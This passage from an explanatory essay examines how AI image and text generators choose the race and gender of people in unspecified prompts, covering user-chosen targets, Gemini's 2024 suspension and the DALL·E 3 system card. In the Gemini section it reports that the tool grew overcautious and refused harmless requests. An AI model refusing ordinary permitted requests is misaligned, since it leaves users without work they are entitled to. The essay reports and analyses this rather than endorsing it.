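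**Leaving the trait out** means the model can't assign it unfairly, and many stories don't need it. It works less well for CEOs, because readers who picture a man will go on doing so, just as they can picture an animal as male when the wording is neutral. The case for leaving out race is stronger when the character is a suspect whose race has no part in the plot. Omission avoids the problems of all three numerical standards, though a name or neighbourhood may still suggest a race.

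**Ask the user.** The user knows whether a CEO is for a novel, a workforce simulation or a recruitment poster. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, built an image tool around this idea:

- The user chooses equal shares, real-world shares or some other target.
- For real-world shares, a language model looks up figures, cites its sources and rates its confidence in them. For doctors, its figures in one example were 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian and 5.8% Black.
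- The program writes separate prompts for each group in those proportions. If the language model finds no reliable figures, the program uses equal shares of six skin types unless the user chooses otherwise.
- An automatic check then measures skin tone in the finished images.

In tests with 36 prompts, the images shifted toward the chosen target. Because the target is written down, other people can see it and object to it. The check is less exact for targets based on race, because people of the same race can have very different skin tones.

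Other tools let users control more than demographics. *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (2025) says that users need to be able to specify the diversity they want, and that earlier methods aimed at preset targets. *T-DIG* (2026) describes training a model on many possible requests for variation, because different people may want different things from the same prompt.

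The weakness of asking users is that the portrayal might harm someone else. Nizam and Davis acknowledge that their tool doesn't prevent biased targets, so a user could ask for 100 burglars who are all Black. Most people also want a story without first answering questions about its demographics, so the developer still has to choose a default.

### Gemini's images of people

In February 2024, Google suspended its Gemini chatbot's ability to generate images of people, three weeks after launching the feature. Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that critics, including Elon Musk, had called the company "woke" because of misleading images of historical figures. Besides the Nazi soldiers mentioned earlier, Huang and colleagues describe Black Vikings that users hadn't asked for, and Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* mentions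 racially diverse American Founding Fathers.

Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained the error in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). The company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Gemini had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

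None of the numerical standards for an invented CEO apply when the context has already settled the trait, even if the prompt doesn't state it. A request to depict the Founding Fathers doesn't mention race, but they were real people whose race is known. A Viking is a harder case because the artist has to invent the person, but the setting still rules out a random choice from today's world population.

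OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) had described a similar approach and some of its risks a few months earlier. In an early trial, the people the image generator produced tended to be white, young and female. OpenAI responded by tuning ChatGPT to add more varied descriptions of people when it rewrote vague prompts. The company acknowledged that the resulting mix might not match the population of any real place. Early versions also added people to scenes where nobody had asked for them, and gave human characteristics to things that weren't human.

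Diversity measures can also do too little. Ferreira gave the same image generator detailed scene descriptions without demographic information, ten neutral and ten slightly negative for each of four occupations. All 20 judges and all 20 pastors were white men, while women and people of colour appeared mostly in the background. Ferreira suggests that the longer prompts bypassed the diversity measures. A developer who tests short prompts could therefore see varied judges and miss the uniform ones that longer prompts produce.

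People often call results like Gemini's overcorrection, which implies that the output went past the right target and that an attempt to fix the opposite problem caused this. Both claims are well supported for Gemini, because we know who the Founding Fathers were and Google said its own tuning was responsible. For the female CEOs, the first claim depends on the target. The share of CEOs the models made female was higher than women's share of the workforce or the population, and higher than half, but someone could defend an even higher target as a corrective. The second claim requires evidence about how developers trained these six models, which counting their characters can't provide.

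Developers could help by publishing their targets and how closely their models match them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, reports how often the system blocks images that break its rules on topics like sex, violence and hate. It includes no figures on the gender or race of the people the system draws when a prompt doesn't specify them.
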